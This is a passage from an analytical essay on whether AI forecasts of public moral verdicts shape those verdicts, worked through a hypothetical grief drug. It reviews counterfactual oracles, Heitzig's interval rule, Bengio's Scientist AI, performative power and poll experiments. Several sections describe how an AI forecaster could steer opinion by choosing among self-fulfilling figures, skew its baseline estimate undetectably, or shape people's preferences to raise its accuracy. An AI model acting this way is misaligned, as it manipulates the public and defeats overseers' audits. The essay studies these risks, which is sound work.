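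Defenders can reply that the baseline is a reference point and was never meant to predict what happens after publication, so the hospital should ask a different question. A developer who wants to know how an announcement changed opinion needs both the baseline and the figure after the announcement, because the five-point effect is the difference between them. Even in Heitzig's own proposal, where the AI reports a range according to a fixed rule, the no-forecast baseline is one end of the range under mild assumptions.

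Warnings are another reason for an AI to forecast what would happen without its forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when we ask about future risks, we want the predictions to help prevent what they describe. If the AI says that people on the drug will neglect their children unless somebody intervenes, the forecast is most useful if somebody intervenes and the neglect never happens.

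I think this reply succeeds as a defence of asking the question, but it does not make publishing the answer harmless.

People who see a published forecast of 45% learn roughly what others think, even if it comes with the words "if they heard no forecast". A vaguer answer, such as "Fewer than half would accept it", can at least stay true, since it holds at both 45% and 40%. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions like this, whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it, but for a different oracle, one whose answers are always public.

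Forecasts from other AIs cause a separate problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, users must not put the same question to a second oracle, because its answer could influence the outcome used to grade the first. Rival companies would break this rule without meaning to. Say two AIs forecast the verdict of the bandwagon public, and the panels that grade each AI have read the other's forecast in the news. When one AI publishes 45%, the other learns to forecast 43%. The first then learns to forecast 42.2%, and both drift towards 41.7%, the self-consistent figure that the design was supposed to avoid. If each AI independently erases 2% of its forecasts, both will erase their forecasts for only one question in 2,500. A shared random draw would make them erase the same ones, but the competitors would have to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several of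 their predictors to future work.

Erasing the message also doesn't remove the drug's own influence on people's verdicts. During an erasure, nobody may use the forecast to decide whether to build the drug, or the independence condition fails. The rest of the time, the company can act on the 45% forecast and sell the drug. The sale can still change verdicts, even though the AI gains nothing from it and so has no incentive to distort its forecast.

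Finally, if nobody has taken a drug, a panel can judge only a description of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. To learn how people would judge the grief drug after living with it, the developers have to give it to some people, and the experience may change how those people judge. If the developers want only a first reaction, a description is enough, but an AI that writes the description can influence the panel even when nobody sees its forecast.

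## The view that influence is acceptable if the forecaster has no choice over it

The counterfactual designs are meant to keep a forecaster's influence out of its answer. Heitzig sees no need for this, because people consult a forecaster to be informed, and information influences what they do. Someone who asks an AI whether their start-up will succeed presumably hopes to act on the answer.

Heitzig worries that several different forecasts may each come true if announced. In the example where the public responds steeply to forecasts, the AI could correctly announce 11%, 50% or 89% approval of the grief drug. The choice of figure would then determine the verdict, and an AI could learn to use that choice to steer the outcome. Heitzig therefore proposes that the AI report a set of figures, using a rule that leaves it no choice.

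### A set that stays true however people read it

It would be too easy to require only that approval ends up somewhere inside the announced set, since "0% to 100%" always passes. It would also be too weak. If the AI announces 40% to 60% and a newspaper prints only the top half, readers react to the top half, and approval may land outside the set. Heitzig's test allows for this:

1. Take a candidate set of figures.
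2. List every way of narrowing it, from the whole set down to single figures and to no figure at all.
3. Work out the approval that would follow if people heard each of these.
4. Pass the set only if these results are exactly the figures in it.
5. Report the smallest set that passes.

Let f(C) be the level of approval that follows when people hear the set of figures C. A set passes when it contains exactly the levels that could follow from announcing any of its subsets, so C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}. Announcing no figure counts as announcing the empty subset, so every set that passes contains the baseline, which is the approval that follows when people hear no figure.

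The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, because enlarging a set can add ways of narrowing it but never removes any. The theorem doesn't require the public's response to be continuous, unlike the one about single self-consistent forecasts. If announcements don't affect the verdict, the set contains only one figure, the ordinary forecast.

The smallest set can look strange. In Heitzig's example, a founder's chance of success is 40% if the founder hears no forecast, and the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 80% and 90%. Vague answers unsettle the founder and move the chance back towards 40%. The smallest set is everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points up to 40%. Few people could use such an answer, so Heitzig suggests allowing only intervals, which fill in the gaps.

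Two assumptions make the smallest interval simple to describe. The first, monotonicity, is that approval responds continuously to a single announced figure and never falls when that figure rises. The second, no overshoot, is that announcing a range never produces approval outside the levels that the individual figures in it would produce. The smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the equilibrium that the AI would reach by announcing the baseline, measuring approval, announcing the new level and so on.

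### The interval for the grief drug

The steep response function is continuous and rises throughout its range, from 10% to 90%, so it meets the monotonicity assumption. Repeated announcements that start at the 45% baseline lead down to 11%, so the interval is 11% to 45%. The interval excludes 50% and 89% because the announcements never reach those values.

The response function covers only single figures, so it doesn't show whether a range would cause overshoot. If people treat a range like its midpoint, there is no overshoot. Announcing 11% to 45% then has the same effect as announcing 28%, and approval ends up at about 21%. But some people might ignore a vague forecast and keep the view they would have held anyway. A narrow range near 11% could then produce slightly more approval than any single figure in it would. This would break the assumption, but the AI could still report 11% to 45%,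 because a pull towards 45% can't take approval outside that interval. If a vague forecast instead made people suspicious of the drug, approval could fall below 11%, and the AI would have to report a wider interval.

The same method works for the other publics, assuming no overshoot and a baseline of 45%.

| Public | Self-consistent forecasts | Smallest interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leans towards the majority, R(p) = 0.25 + 0.4p | 41.7% | 41.7% to 45% |
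| Leans against it, R(p) = 0.65 − 0.4p | 46.4% | 45% to 47% |
| Campaigns start on either side of 50% | none | 40% to 60% |
| Responds steeply | 11%, 50%, 89% | 11% to 45% |

The contrarian public violates monotonicity, and its interval extends past the equilibrium because announcing 45% produces 47%. The public with rival campaigns best supports the proposal, because no single announced figure comes true there, but the AI can correctly announce a range of 40% to 60%.

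Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, which uses the smallest set that passes the test and contains every self-consistent figure. For the steep public, this gives an interval of about 11% to 89%. Under the same two assumptions, every narrowing of the interval still leads to a result inside it, but the interval no longer runs from the baseline to a single equilibrium. Heitzig describes choosing between saying as little as possible and treating all the equilibria alike as a real modelling decision.

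### What a regulator could do with it

Suppose a regulator will allow the drug only if most people accept it. An answer of 11% to 45% seems enough to refuse the drug, since approval stays below half whichever part of the range people hear. If the regulator required only 30% approval, the same answer would not be enough to decide. Heitzig suggests that a safety check on an estimate of harm could allow an action, refuse it or defer, depending on where the range lies. A regulator could similarly defer when the threshold falls within the range.

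But the guarantee covers only the figures people might take from the range. If another forecaster announced 55%, repeated polls would raise approval to 89%. A regulator who saw only "11% to 45%" might conclude that the public was firmly against the drug, even though a slightly higher published figure would have led to a majority in favour. The wider interval shows the regulator that the verdict depends on what people hear, and that a forecast can't settle whether the majority is in favour.

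The narrower interval also depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 49%, the AI would report 11% to 49%, and with 51% it would report 51% to 89%. An ordinary survey of a thousand people can't reliably distinguish between those baselines. Heitzig accepts that the smallest set can be "captured" by whichever side the baseline falls on. The even-handed variant avoids this but gives a vaguer answer.

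The AI may still have some choice, because the rule fixes the report only after the AI has estimated the baseline and the response function. An AI with a reason to favour the drug could raise its baseline estimate by two points, and the rule would carry that bias into the report. This would be hard to detect, because we observe only the outcome that follows the report the AI actually makes. How to estimate people's responses to the other possible reports is one of Heitzig's open questions.

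### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The rule therefore requires a predictor with no incentive to distort its estimates. Bengio and colleagues' design, the Scientist AI, is meant to provide one by separating a *Predictor*, which only estimates probabilities, from a *Scaffold*, the code that decides which estimates to release. Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to develop the Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that the system was still under construction.

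The Predictor treats an announced forecast as an intervention. It estimates what approval would be if somebody simply set the announcement to 60%. Setting the announcement may change the probabilities it assigns to later events, but not to earlier ones. The 60% is therefore not evidence that the drug was already popular, as it normally would be if a good forecaster had announced it. Because the intervention is hypothetical, the Predictor can estimate the response function without announcing anything.

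Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) admit in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the design, that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives one reason, which is that if the training data contain no cases where a prediction affected its outcome, it is unclear how the AI will treat its own influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions have effects and adding the results to the data. That may teach the Predictor the general idea, but toy situations are very different from a national argument about grief.

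Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor's training *consequence-invariant* because it never rewards influence. They express this as a symmetry. If two futures look equally likely given the past, swapping them should not change the Predictor's training.

They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as it announces between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a Predictor could move the marker to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. A Predictor that obeys the symmetry can't do this, because if it pushes the marker right at +5, it must push it left by the same amount at −5, away from the target.

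However, a Predictor that always pulls the marker back to zero passes the test, because zero is its own mirror image. Similarly, a forecaster that nudged every divided public towards an even split might pass. The symmetry also places no constraint on a forecaster when the past already distinguishes the two futures, as it usually does for a real moral question. People have a long history with medicines and mourning, so acceptance and rejection of the drug are unlikely to be mirror images.

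A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper about the Scientist AI, argued that something equivalent to persistent goals can arise wherever a predictor's model of the world is wrong. For example, a Predictor that consistently overestimated support for new medicines would keep publishing figures that were too high. If people tend to adopt views they think are popular, these figures would raise approval of each new drug, as if that were the Predictor's goal. Consequence-invariant training removes the incentive to make such errors, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining errors cancel out.

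### Moral claims as things people said

If a widow writes in a newspaper that the grief drug is wrong, the Predictor's training data record only that she wrote this, and when and where. That record is true whether or not the drug is wrong. Bengio and colleagues chose this format partly to avoid disputes about whether moral claims can be true at all, since everyone can agree that somebody said "torture is wrong".

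This suits the forecasting of verdicts. Whether a randomly chosen adult will tell a survey that the drug is acceptable is a question about what somebody will say. The Predictor can answer 45% without estimating who is right, and the answer can be checked against the survey. Whether the drug is acceptable is a different question. If moral claims have truth values, the Predictor would estimate the probability that "The drug is acceptable" is true. If they don't, the sentence is like "Red is the best color", which the design does not accept as a statement about the world. A newspaper that reported the 45% as the AI's confidence that the drug is acceptable would be confusing the two questions.

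A verdict is a judgment, but the records contain only statements. Bengio and colleagues count people's beliefs among the things that nobody can observe directly, so the Predictor has to infer them. Announcing a forecast can make people's statements a less accurate guide to their judgments. After hearing that most people reject the drug, some supporters may keep quiet without changing their minds. The Predictor could then correctly forecast the new survey result even though people's judgments hadn't changed.

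Access is also a practical obstacle. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version might be safe if users could ask only for facts, not about the behaviour of agents. The restriction is meant to stop people from asking, for instance, what an expert chemist would do to make LSD, but read literally, it also rules out asking how people will judge a drug. Only users with special access, perhaps a regulator or the company itself, could then ask for moral forecasts, and they would privately learn which announcements would sway the public.

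### Who picks the figure

The Predictor can estimate what would follow from any announcement, so it doesn't need a self-consistent forecast. The problem of several self-consistent answers returns when the Scaffold has to release a single forecast. For a query y in context x, Bengio and colleagues want the released figure q to satisfy q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)), where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks an intervention. If no figure satisfies this equation, the Scaffold can release one that comes close. If several do, it must choose among them by explicit criteria that outsiders can audit.

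Most of the criteria they list don't help choose a figure to announce to the steep public. One is how closely the result matches the announced figure, but 11%, 50% and 89% all produce an exact match. Another is how well the Predictor fits its fixed data, which is the same whatever the Scaffold announces.

An auditor might turn to expected accuracy instead, since, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a self-consistent forecast can still score arbitrarily badly. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasts of 11% and 89% both get a better score of 0.10. This criterion favours the forecasts that leave people most united, regardless of which verdict they unite on.

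Bengio and colleagues also allow the Scaffold to prefer the figure with the lower predicted chance of harm. They leave the definition of harm to humans and call it a very difficult normative question. In the case of the grief drug, announcing 89% might lead more people to take the drug and stop visiting the grave, while announcing 11% might leave people in months of pain that they could have avoided. Deciding which of these outcomes count as harm comes close to answering the question that the public was supposed to decide.

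Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing without regard to consequences, such as by picking the answer that commits least about the future. That answer is presumably 50%, which a small error would undo. Heitzig offers the smallest set as another candidate for this step. It treats acceptance and rejection alike and needs no definition of harm, but the Scaffold would have to release a range rather than the single figure that Bengio and colleagues specify.

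The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast. A safety check built on the Predictor compares the odds of harm if the AI releases the forecast with the odds if it doesn't, and blocks the release if the increase is too large. This assumes that withholding is the safe default, which may be wrong if people are already acting on a worse forecast from another source.

### What remains of the choice

Somebody still chooses under either proposal, but the defence is that they do so openly and in advance. A company that announced 89% could no longer pretend that accuracy left it no alternative, because an auditor could ask why it hadn't announced 11%. This is better than having an AI make the choice unobserved. Either proposal works best if the rule predates the drug. Once the company knows how the public responds, it can work out that one version of Heitzig's rule gives "11% to 45%" and the other "11%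 to 89%", and lobby for the version whose upper figure it prefers.

Readers of the forecast can also choose which outcome it produces. Suppose the AI reports a range of 11% to 89%. If the company advertises that up to 89% of people could accept the drug, and people hear only that number, approval goes to 89%. If opponents first publicize "as few as 11%", approval goes to 11%. The report is correct either way. Heitzig's test is designed to ensure this, since both headlines are narrowings of the set, but it does not protect the public from being swayed by selective quotation.

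Bengio and colleagues prove a safety result about the Predictor. They argue that only a tiny fraction of Predictors with similar training errors are dangerous, and that no training signal would lead to those. The chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most the largest such fraction multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. The argument is plausible for harms that need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the safety check to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number they offer only to give a sense of scale.

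A single announcement on the wrong side of 50% can tip the steep public. One modest error in the Predictor's estimates could produce that announcement, so the rarity of coordinated errors offers little reassurance here.

The result also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that other developers build on top of the Predictor. For example, an agent that invents drugs and decides how to present them could ask an honest Predictor how people would respond to every possible figure and description, then use the combination that sells the most.

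## The view that no forecast of a moral verdict is neutral

The designs described so far try to make a forecast safe by controlling how an AI arrives at it. Several philosophers focus instead on its effects. They treat forecasting what people will do or want as a way of acting on them, and say that whoever issues or uses a forecast must therefore justify its effects, even if it comes true. Their examples come from policing, criminal courts and hospitals, where people can lose their freedom or their lives because of a forecast.

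### How accuracy can hide a fault

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) ask what is wrong with a self-fulfilling forecast apart from any harm it does. They define it as a prediction that comes true because of how somebody used it. Someone has to find the prediction credible and rely on it, and the outcome has to be sensitive to that reliance. A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if the outcome would have happened without it. For example, a man might reject the grief drug because he read that most people do, even though his sister would otherwise have persuaded him to. The forecast is still self-fulfilling in his case because it changed his mind.

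Sometimes a forecast affects only the measurement. A teacher who hears that a pupil will do well may set harder work, so that the pupil learns more, or may mark the same work more generously. Likewise, a pollster who has read that most people accept the drug might record "I suppose it's all right for some" as a yes, so that the forecast comes true without anybody changing their mind.

King and Mertens think the distinctive problem is that such forecasts produce "errors without error signals". They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, unaware that a software bug has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime, so the predictions look good. Another captain changes which officers patrol those areas but not how many, finds that the predictions are wrong and starts looking for the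 fault. A third sends officers away from the predicted areas, and the low crime figures there are also a sign that something is wrong.

An equally bad fault could go unnoticed with the public that responds steeply to forecasts. Suppose the AI malfunctions and announces either 20% or 80% approval by coin toss. Announcing 20% leads to about 15% approval, and announcing 80% leads to about 85%, so either forecast is only about five points off. A panel that had heard no forecast would still give 45% approval, which is 25 points from the first forecast and 35 from the second.

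A company that compared every forecast with a later survey would seem careful, and each success would give it more reason to trust the AI. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. The loop could be worse for announced forecasts than for patrols, because the public's trust would grow too. As people believe the announcements more, they respond more strongly, which makes it easier for a bad forecast to come true.

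It is also hard to hold anyone responsible, because the forecaster can say it only predicted the outcome and the company can say it only relied on the prediction. King and Mertens quote business advice that makes this worse by telling firms to keep their statisticians apart from the managers who use the results. Bengio and colleagues also separate prediction from use, but their Scaffold at least leaves a record of the choice that outsiders can audit.

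King and Mertens argue that a fully informed group can't deliberately make a prediction come true and still treat it as a prediction. If everyone knew that the AI announced 89% because the announcement would produce 89%, the announcement would be closer to a proposal than a prediction. People who like to side with the majority might still go along with it, since they would expect others to. But the response function would probably change, and the AI would have to estimate it again.

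These objections apply most strongly to forecasts that come true, because there is no error to prompt an investigation. If the AI announces 45% to the bandwagon public and the result is 43%, the two-point error at least gives somebody a reason to investigate.

### A risk score that helps to cause the crime

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) examine software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In their hypothetical case, the police arrest Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, for possessing drugs with intent to sell. The software rates him high-risk, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. A cellmate extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man who owes the gang money. The prediction was right, but Terrell might never have killed anyone if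 the judge had ignored it.

For a risk score to fulfil itself in this way, it must affect the sentence, and prison must make people more likely to reoffend. There is evidence for both, but Khosrowi and van Basshuysen don't claim to have found a real defendant to whom both happened. A Wisconsin court cited Eric Loomis's score from a tool called COMPAS when it ruled out probation, but later said it would have imposed the same sentence even if it hadn't considered the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that, to show the score made no difference, the court needed to say it would have imposed the same sentence if the score had been low.

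Past sentencing can also contaminate the data that developers use to build and test these tools. For example, if judges have been especially likely to jail people with blue hair, and prison makes people reoffend, blue hair will predict reoffending. A tool that uses hair colour will then pass a test against the records. But if developers compare only people who received the same sentence, hair colour will not predict reoffending. Membership of a violent extremist group probably still will, because it affects reoffending in other ways.

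Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that developers have a duty to provide a separate forecast for each possible sentence. If the risk is 60% after prison and 30% after probation, the judge can see that the sentence is part of the cause, and the defendant's lawyer can challenge it on that basis. They don't want to ban the tools in the meantime, because a judge's private hunch can lead to the same chain of events and is harder to inspect.

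Much of this applies to the grief drug. The AI can forecast approval separately for each announcement and for building or withholding the drug, much as in Boeken and colleagues' conditional forecasts. Its data could also have the blue-hair problem. If earlier AIs predicted that people would accept pills but reject brain implants, companies may have sold only the pills, and people may have grown used to them. A new AI could then learn that people approve of pills, when they approve of what is familiar.

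The comparison is weaker on harm, because a killing is terrible and a fall in approval from 45% to 40% is not obviously bad. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also want risk scores to reflect only causes that don't depend on the prediction. An AI can leave the effect of its own announcement out of its forecast, but it shouldn't leave out everything people learn from each other's opinions, because that is partly how they form moral views. Terrell also had no say in how the score affected him, whereas someone who reads a forecast about the drug can disagree with it. Bereaved people who never get the drug because of a forecast are in a position more like his.

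### Predicting what a patient would want

Forecasts of patients' wishes are closer to forecasts of moral verdicts, since both concern what people judge to be right for them. Doctors should respect a patient's preferences, but an unconscious patient can't state them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives guessed wrongly in about a third of hypothetical cases. In 2014 Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would use facts such as age, religion and education to estimate what a patient wanted. A newer proposal is to train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

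Sharadin objects in *Predicting and Preferring* that such a prediction can become more accurate in two ways. Developers can improve the model, or something can change the patient's preference until it matches the prediction. Training that rewards only accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

Changing someone's preferences is not always wrong. Sharadin's example of a harmless change is coming to like cilantro after moving to Mexico City. A doctor might also be justified in trying to persuade a Christian Scientist to accept a blood transfusion, because the patient's health is at stake. Improving a model's accuracy does not justify changing someone's preferences. In a comic dialogue, a model called Happy Patient predicts that a patient will prefer radiation to surgery. The patient prefers surgery, so the doctor brings out gruesome pictures of surgical accidents and complains that the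 patient is ruining the model's accuracy.

Sharadin accepts that predictions may influence people, since simply telling people that they prefer something may make them prefer it, and a predictor that nobody is allowed to hear is useless. He rules out shaping a preference *as a means* to accuracy. Hospitals can keep doctors from doing this by making sure that nobody benefits from the model's score. To rule it out for the model itself, developers would have to show that its training gives it no incentive to shape preferences, and Sharadin thinks that they don't know how. Until they do, he says, ethics boards should block research on these predictors that involves patients.

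A prediction can't change what an unconscious patient wants, because the patient can't hear it. The objection is therefore stronger when people see the prediction while they can still decide. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, welcome a suggestion that would allow this. The predictor would fill in a person's *advance directive*, a document that records their wishes in case they later can't express them, and the person would approve or edit it. Some people would presumably sign whatever the predictor wrote, and the prediction would then match their recorded wishes perfectly.

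Earp and colleagues set out to answer every published criticism they know of. They respond to Sharadin's complaint that small changes in a question's wording can change a language model's prediction, but not to his argument about shaping preferences. Their main defence is that relatives make mistakes too. They cite an early prototype with an accuracy of up to 70.6%, which matches or beats typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. This is a good reply to the objection that the predictors are too inaccurate, but Sharadin's worry is about how a predictor might become accurate.

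They do describe a standard test that would help, in which researchers ask healthy people what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and compare the answers with the model's predictions. If those people never see the predictions, the model can't improve its score by influencing them. This test is close to Armstrong and O'Rourke's use of erased forecasts, and it suggests that developers can give more assurance than Sharadin allowed. The test would not cover a model that keeps learning from patients who have already seen its predictions.

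### Asking people instead

Many critics of the predictors would rather ask people what they want. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin favours strong incentives to write advance directives, such as requiring one for subsidized non-emergency care. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no instructions, but they want developers to put more effort into tools that help people plan ahead.

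They argue that an expressed wish is better evidence than an inferred one and also has a different kind of authority. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that signing the document is itself a decision rather than a clue to what the person would decide. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* similarly holds that a prediction must not replace the account of patients who can still speak for themselves. The same applies to the public. Even if an AI could perfectly forecast a referendum on the grief drug, nobody would have voted, and the forecast would not authorize anyone to sell the drug.

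Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes a middle option in which an AI finds relevant passages in a patient's emails and shows them word for word, with their dates and context. Marchegiani argues that if the emails contain a clear statement about life support, the family should read the statement itself. If they don't, a model trained on them will fill the gap with patterns from the general population while still sounding like the patient. An AI could similarly collect what people have already written about grief and medication. But it would still have to choose which passages to show and in what order, and that choice could also sway the reader.

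Asking people has practical problems too. Earp and colleagues point out that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write advance directives, and that people may give answers that make them look good to their families. An AI that invents thousands of options also can't ask the public to consider each one carefully, which is much of the reason to forecast verdicts.

More fundamentally, asking people to predict their own behaviour can change it. Psychologists have found in several settings that people then tend to act as they predicted, even when they would otherwise have acted differently. This is the *self-prophecy effect*. In 1987 Greenwald and colleagues described it as a remarkably simple way to influence people, because it only requires asking them whether they will do something. A survey that asks "Would you take this drug after a death in the family?" might therefore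 make some people more likely to take it.

These findings are about behaviour, so they don't show that asking people for a moral verdict affects the verdict in the same way. But most people have no verdict on a drug they have never heard of. They have to form one when a pollster describes the drug and asks whether it is acceptable, and they may feel bound by it later. Even the 45% baseline depends on somebody telling people about the drug.

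### What makes some forecasts worse than others

If questions also influence people, then no way of consulting them is neutral. Giving no forecast isn't neutral either, because members of the bandwagon public who hear none wrongly assume that opinion is evenly split, and this mistake keeps approval at 45%. A forecast's lack of neutrality is therefore a reason to expect a justification for it, and some forecasts need a much better one than others. It is not by itself a reason to ask people instead or to tell them nothing.

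One consideration is how far the forecaster could move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this, *performative power*, which researchers developed for digital platforms:

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and "dist" is the distance between them. The measure covers any action the firm could take, even if it never takes it.

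For the grief drug, we can count the distance as 1 if an announcement changes a person's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. We also assume that each announcement moves people in only one direction. The bandwagon public's approval can range from 25% to 65%, depending on what the AI announces. Both ends are 20 points from the baseline, so the AI's performative power is 0.20. With the steep public, announcing 100% would raise approval from 45% to 90%, which gives a power of 0.45.

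If the AI may announce only figures that come true, its power over the bandwagon public falls to 0.03, but its power over the steep public is still 0.44. A rule against false forecasts therefore protects the bandwagon public quite well and the steep public hardly at all. The measure also detects changes that a poll would miss. If a forecast leads a tenth of people to start approving of the drug and another tenth to stop, overall approval stays the same, but a fifth of people have changed their verdict.

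In a simple economic model, performative power is highest for a monopoly. It rises when a firm can tailor its predictions to individuals and falls when people have alternatives. An AI assistant that told each user what "people like you" think of the drug would therefore need closer monitoring than one national forecast among many. In the same model, two firms that offer identical services have no performative power, because users can switch from either one to the other. That result probably doesn't apply to published moral forecasts, since people can't forget a headline at will, and two AIs that announce the same figure might reinforce each other.

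It also matters whether the forecaster benefits from the influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a forecaster's score into *learning*, which is how well the forecast fits people as they are now, and *steering*, which is the change in the score that comes from changing them. The table applies this split to the bandwagon public, using the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Announced figure | Score if nobody reacted | Change from steering | Final score |
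| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.2475 | −0.0020 | 0.2455 |
| 41.7% | 0.2486 | −0.0056 | 0.2431 |
| 25% | 0.2875 | −0.0500 | 0.2375 |

The 25% forecast describes people least accurately but gets the best final score, entirely because of steering. This is the kind of accuracy that Sharadin objects to. But steering also slightly improves the scores of the other two forecasts, even if an AI announced 45% because it was the baseline, or 41.7% because it would come true. The table shows how much each forecast's score improved by moving people, but finding out whether the AI moved them for that purpose requires knowing how it chose the figure.

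## How far announced forecasts move moral judgment, and in which direction

The bandwagon public shifts its verdict by four points for every ten-point change in the announced figure, and the steep public shifts much further around the middle of the scale. Both publics are hypothetical. If real people barely react to announcements, the baseline verdict, the self-consistent forecast and Heitzig's interval all come to nearly the same figure, and it matters little which of them an AI publishes.

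An AI could announce at least three things about the grief drug. It could report present opinion ("45% of people accept it"), predict a change of opinion ("most people will accept it within ten years") or predict an event ("it will go on sale next spring whatever people think"). People may react differently to each. Most of the experiments were about politics or money.

### Announcing what people think now

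Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies*, measured the slope most directly. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and publicly funding election campaigns. After some unrelated questions, each person saw a figure for national support and answered again. The figure was described as an average of the best polls but was chosen at random between 20% and 80%, in steps of five percentage points.

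Raising the announced figure from 20% to 80% increased people's own support by 8.1 points, or about 0.135 points for each one-point increase in the announced figure. This slope is a third of the bandwagon public's, though given sampling error it could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.21.

The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for campaign funding, and only the free trade result was statistically significant. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that free trade showed a larger effect because Americans had weaker views on it, knew less about what others thought, and couldn't simply follow their party. All three conditions would probably also hold for a drug that nobody has heard of.

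They also estimated how the effect depends on a person's starting point, which is more useful for new options. For somebody who started at 50, with no leaning either way, the effect was 18.8 points, a slope of 0.31. The effect shrank by 0.38 points for every point a person started away from 50, so people already certain of their vote hardly moved. Still, somebody at 50 on free trade may not care, whereas somebody undecided about the grief drug may care a great deal and be torn.

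In their published article, Rothschild and Malhotra report that a straight line fitted the responses as well as a curve did, so it is doubtful that only low figures change support. They had at first reported that hearing that few people supported a policy lowered support, but hearing that many did failed to raise it. If that were right, an honest forecast of 45% could lower approval of the drug, while a company that announced 80% would gain nothing.

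A Norwegian experiment with 4,582 participants comes closer to moral questions, and it also tested the loop of repeated announcements on real people. Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions*, asked members of a national survey panel whether Norway should accept more Syrian refugees and whether measles vaccination should be mandatory. They turned the first 10 to 15 answers into a pie chart. Of the next 425 people, some saw the chart before answering and the others didn't. The next group's chart showed the answers of those who had seen the first one, and so on.

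On refugees, the first chart happened to show only 40% in favour, clearly below the real level. Of those who saw it, 52% were in favour, as were 61% of those who saw the next chart. If Norwegians had been like the steep public, support would have fallen from the announced 40% to 35% and then 28%. The people who saw charts did not differ significantly from those who didn't on either question.

This is good evidence against a steep response on these two issues, but it doesn't rule out a gentle one. If half of each sample of 425 saw the chart, chance could produce a gap of nine or ten points between the halves, while a slope of 0.135 would produce a gap of less than three. On vaccination, the first chart showed 93% agreement, which left little room for support to rise.

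The charts also reduced the number of people who chose the neutral answer by between 25% and 29%. A forecast about the grief drug might likewise lead undecided people to take sides in roughly equal numbers, leaving total approval unchanged. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) offers more evidence that news reports of the public's policy preferences can be self-reinforcing, but only under some conditions.

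### Announcing what people will come to think

Psychologists use the term *dynamic norm* for information that opinion or behaviour is shifting. In an article for the politics website Good Authority, Malhotra and Rothschild suggested that people may join a majority when they learn that it is growing, and gave American support for same-sex marriage as a possible example. That support rose from 37% to 58% in less than ten years, too fast to be explained only by younger people replacing older people who died. But politicians were also changing their positions over the same period, and the experiment can't separate these causes because it showed people a single level of support for each policy and no trend.

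A forecast of future opinion might have more effect than a poll. Someone unsure about the drug might reason that people will change their minds because they have seen what it does, and take that as a reason to accept it now. A forecast could also have less effect, since a prediction is easier to dismiss than a count of what people have already said. And the widow who believes in mourning may hear the forecast as a claim that her view is dying out, and defend it harder. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the slope from the poll experiments to a forecast like "most people will accept the drug within ten years".

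### Announcing what will happen anyway

When people learn that they are about to lose a freedom, they may come to like the restriction because it seems settled (*rationalization*) or grow more attached to the freedom because it is under threat (*reactance*). Psychologists had evidence for both. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that which response people have depends on whether the restriction is certain.

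In their first study, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some read nothing more. The rest also read that the government had decided to lower the limits. Some of them were told that the law would definitely take effect, and others that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing more, those told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (standardized effect 0.26), while those told it was probable viewed them less favourably (−0.18, just short of statistical significance). The effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40), and infrequent drivers hardly reacted.

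In the second study, 258 Americans read about a plan to ban phone use while driving. They cared less about being able to use a phone if the ban was certain, and more if officials might still reject it, even when the chance of rejection was "quite small". Participants who read that the ban was planned for India showed neither reaction. Laurin and colleagues took this as evidence that people weren't just inferring from a law's chances of passing whether it was a good idea.

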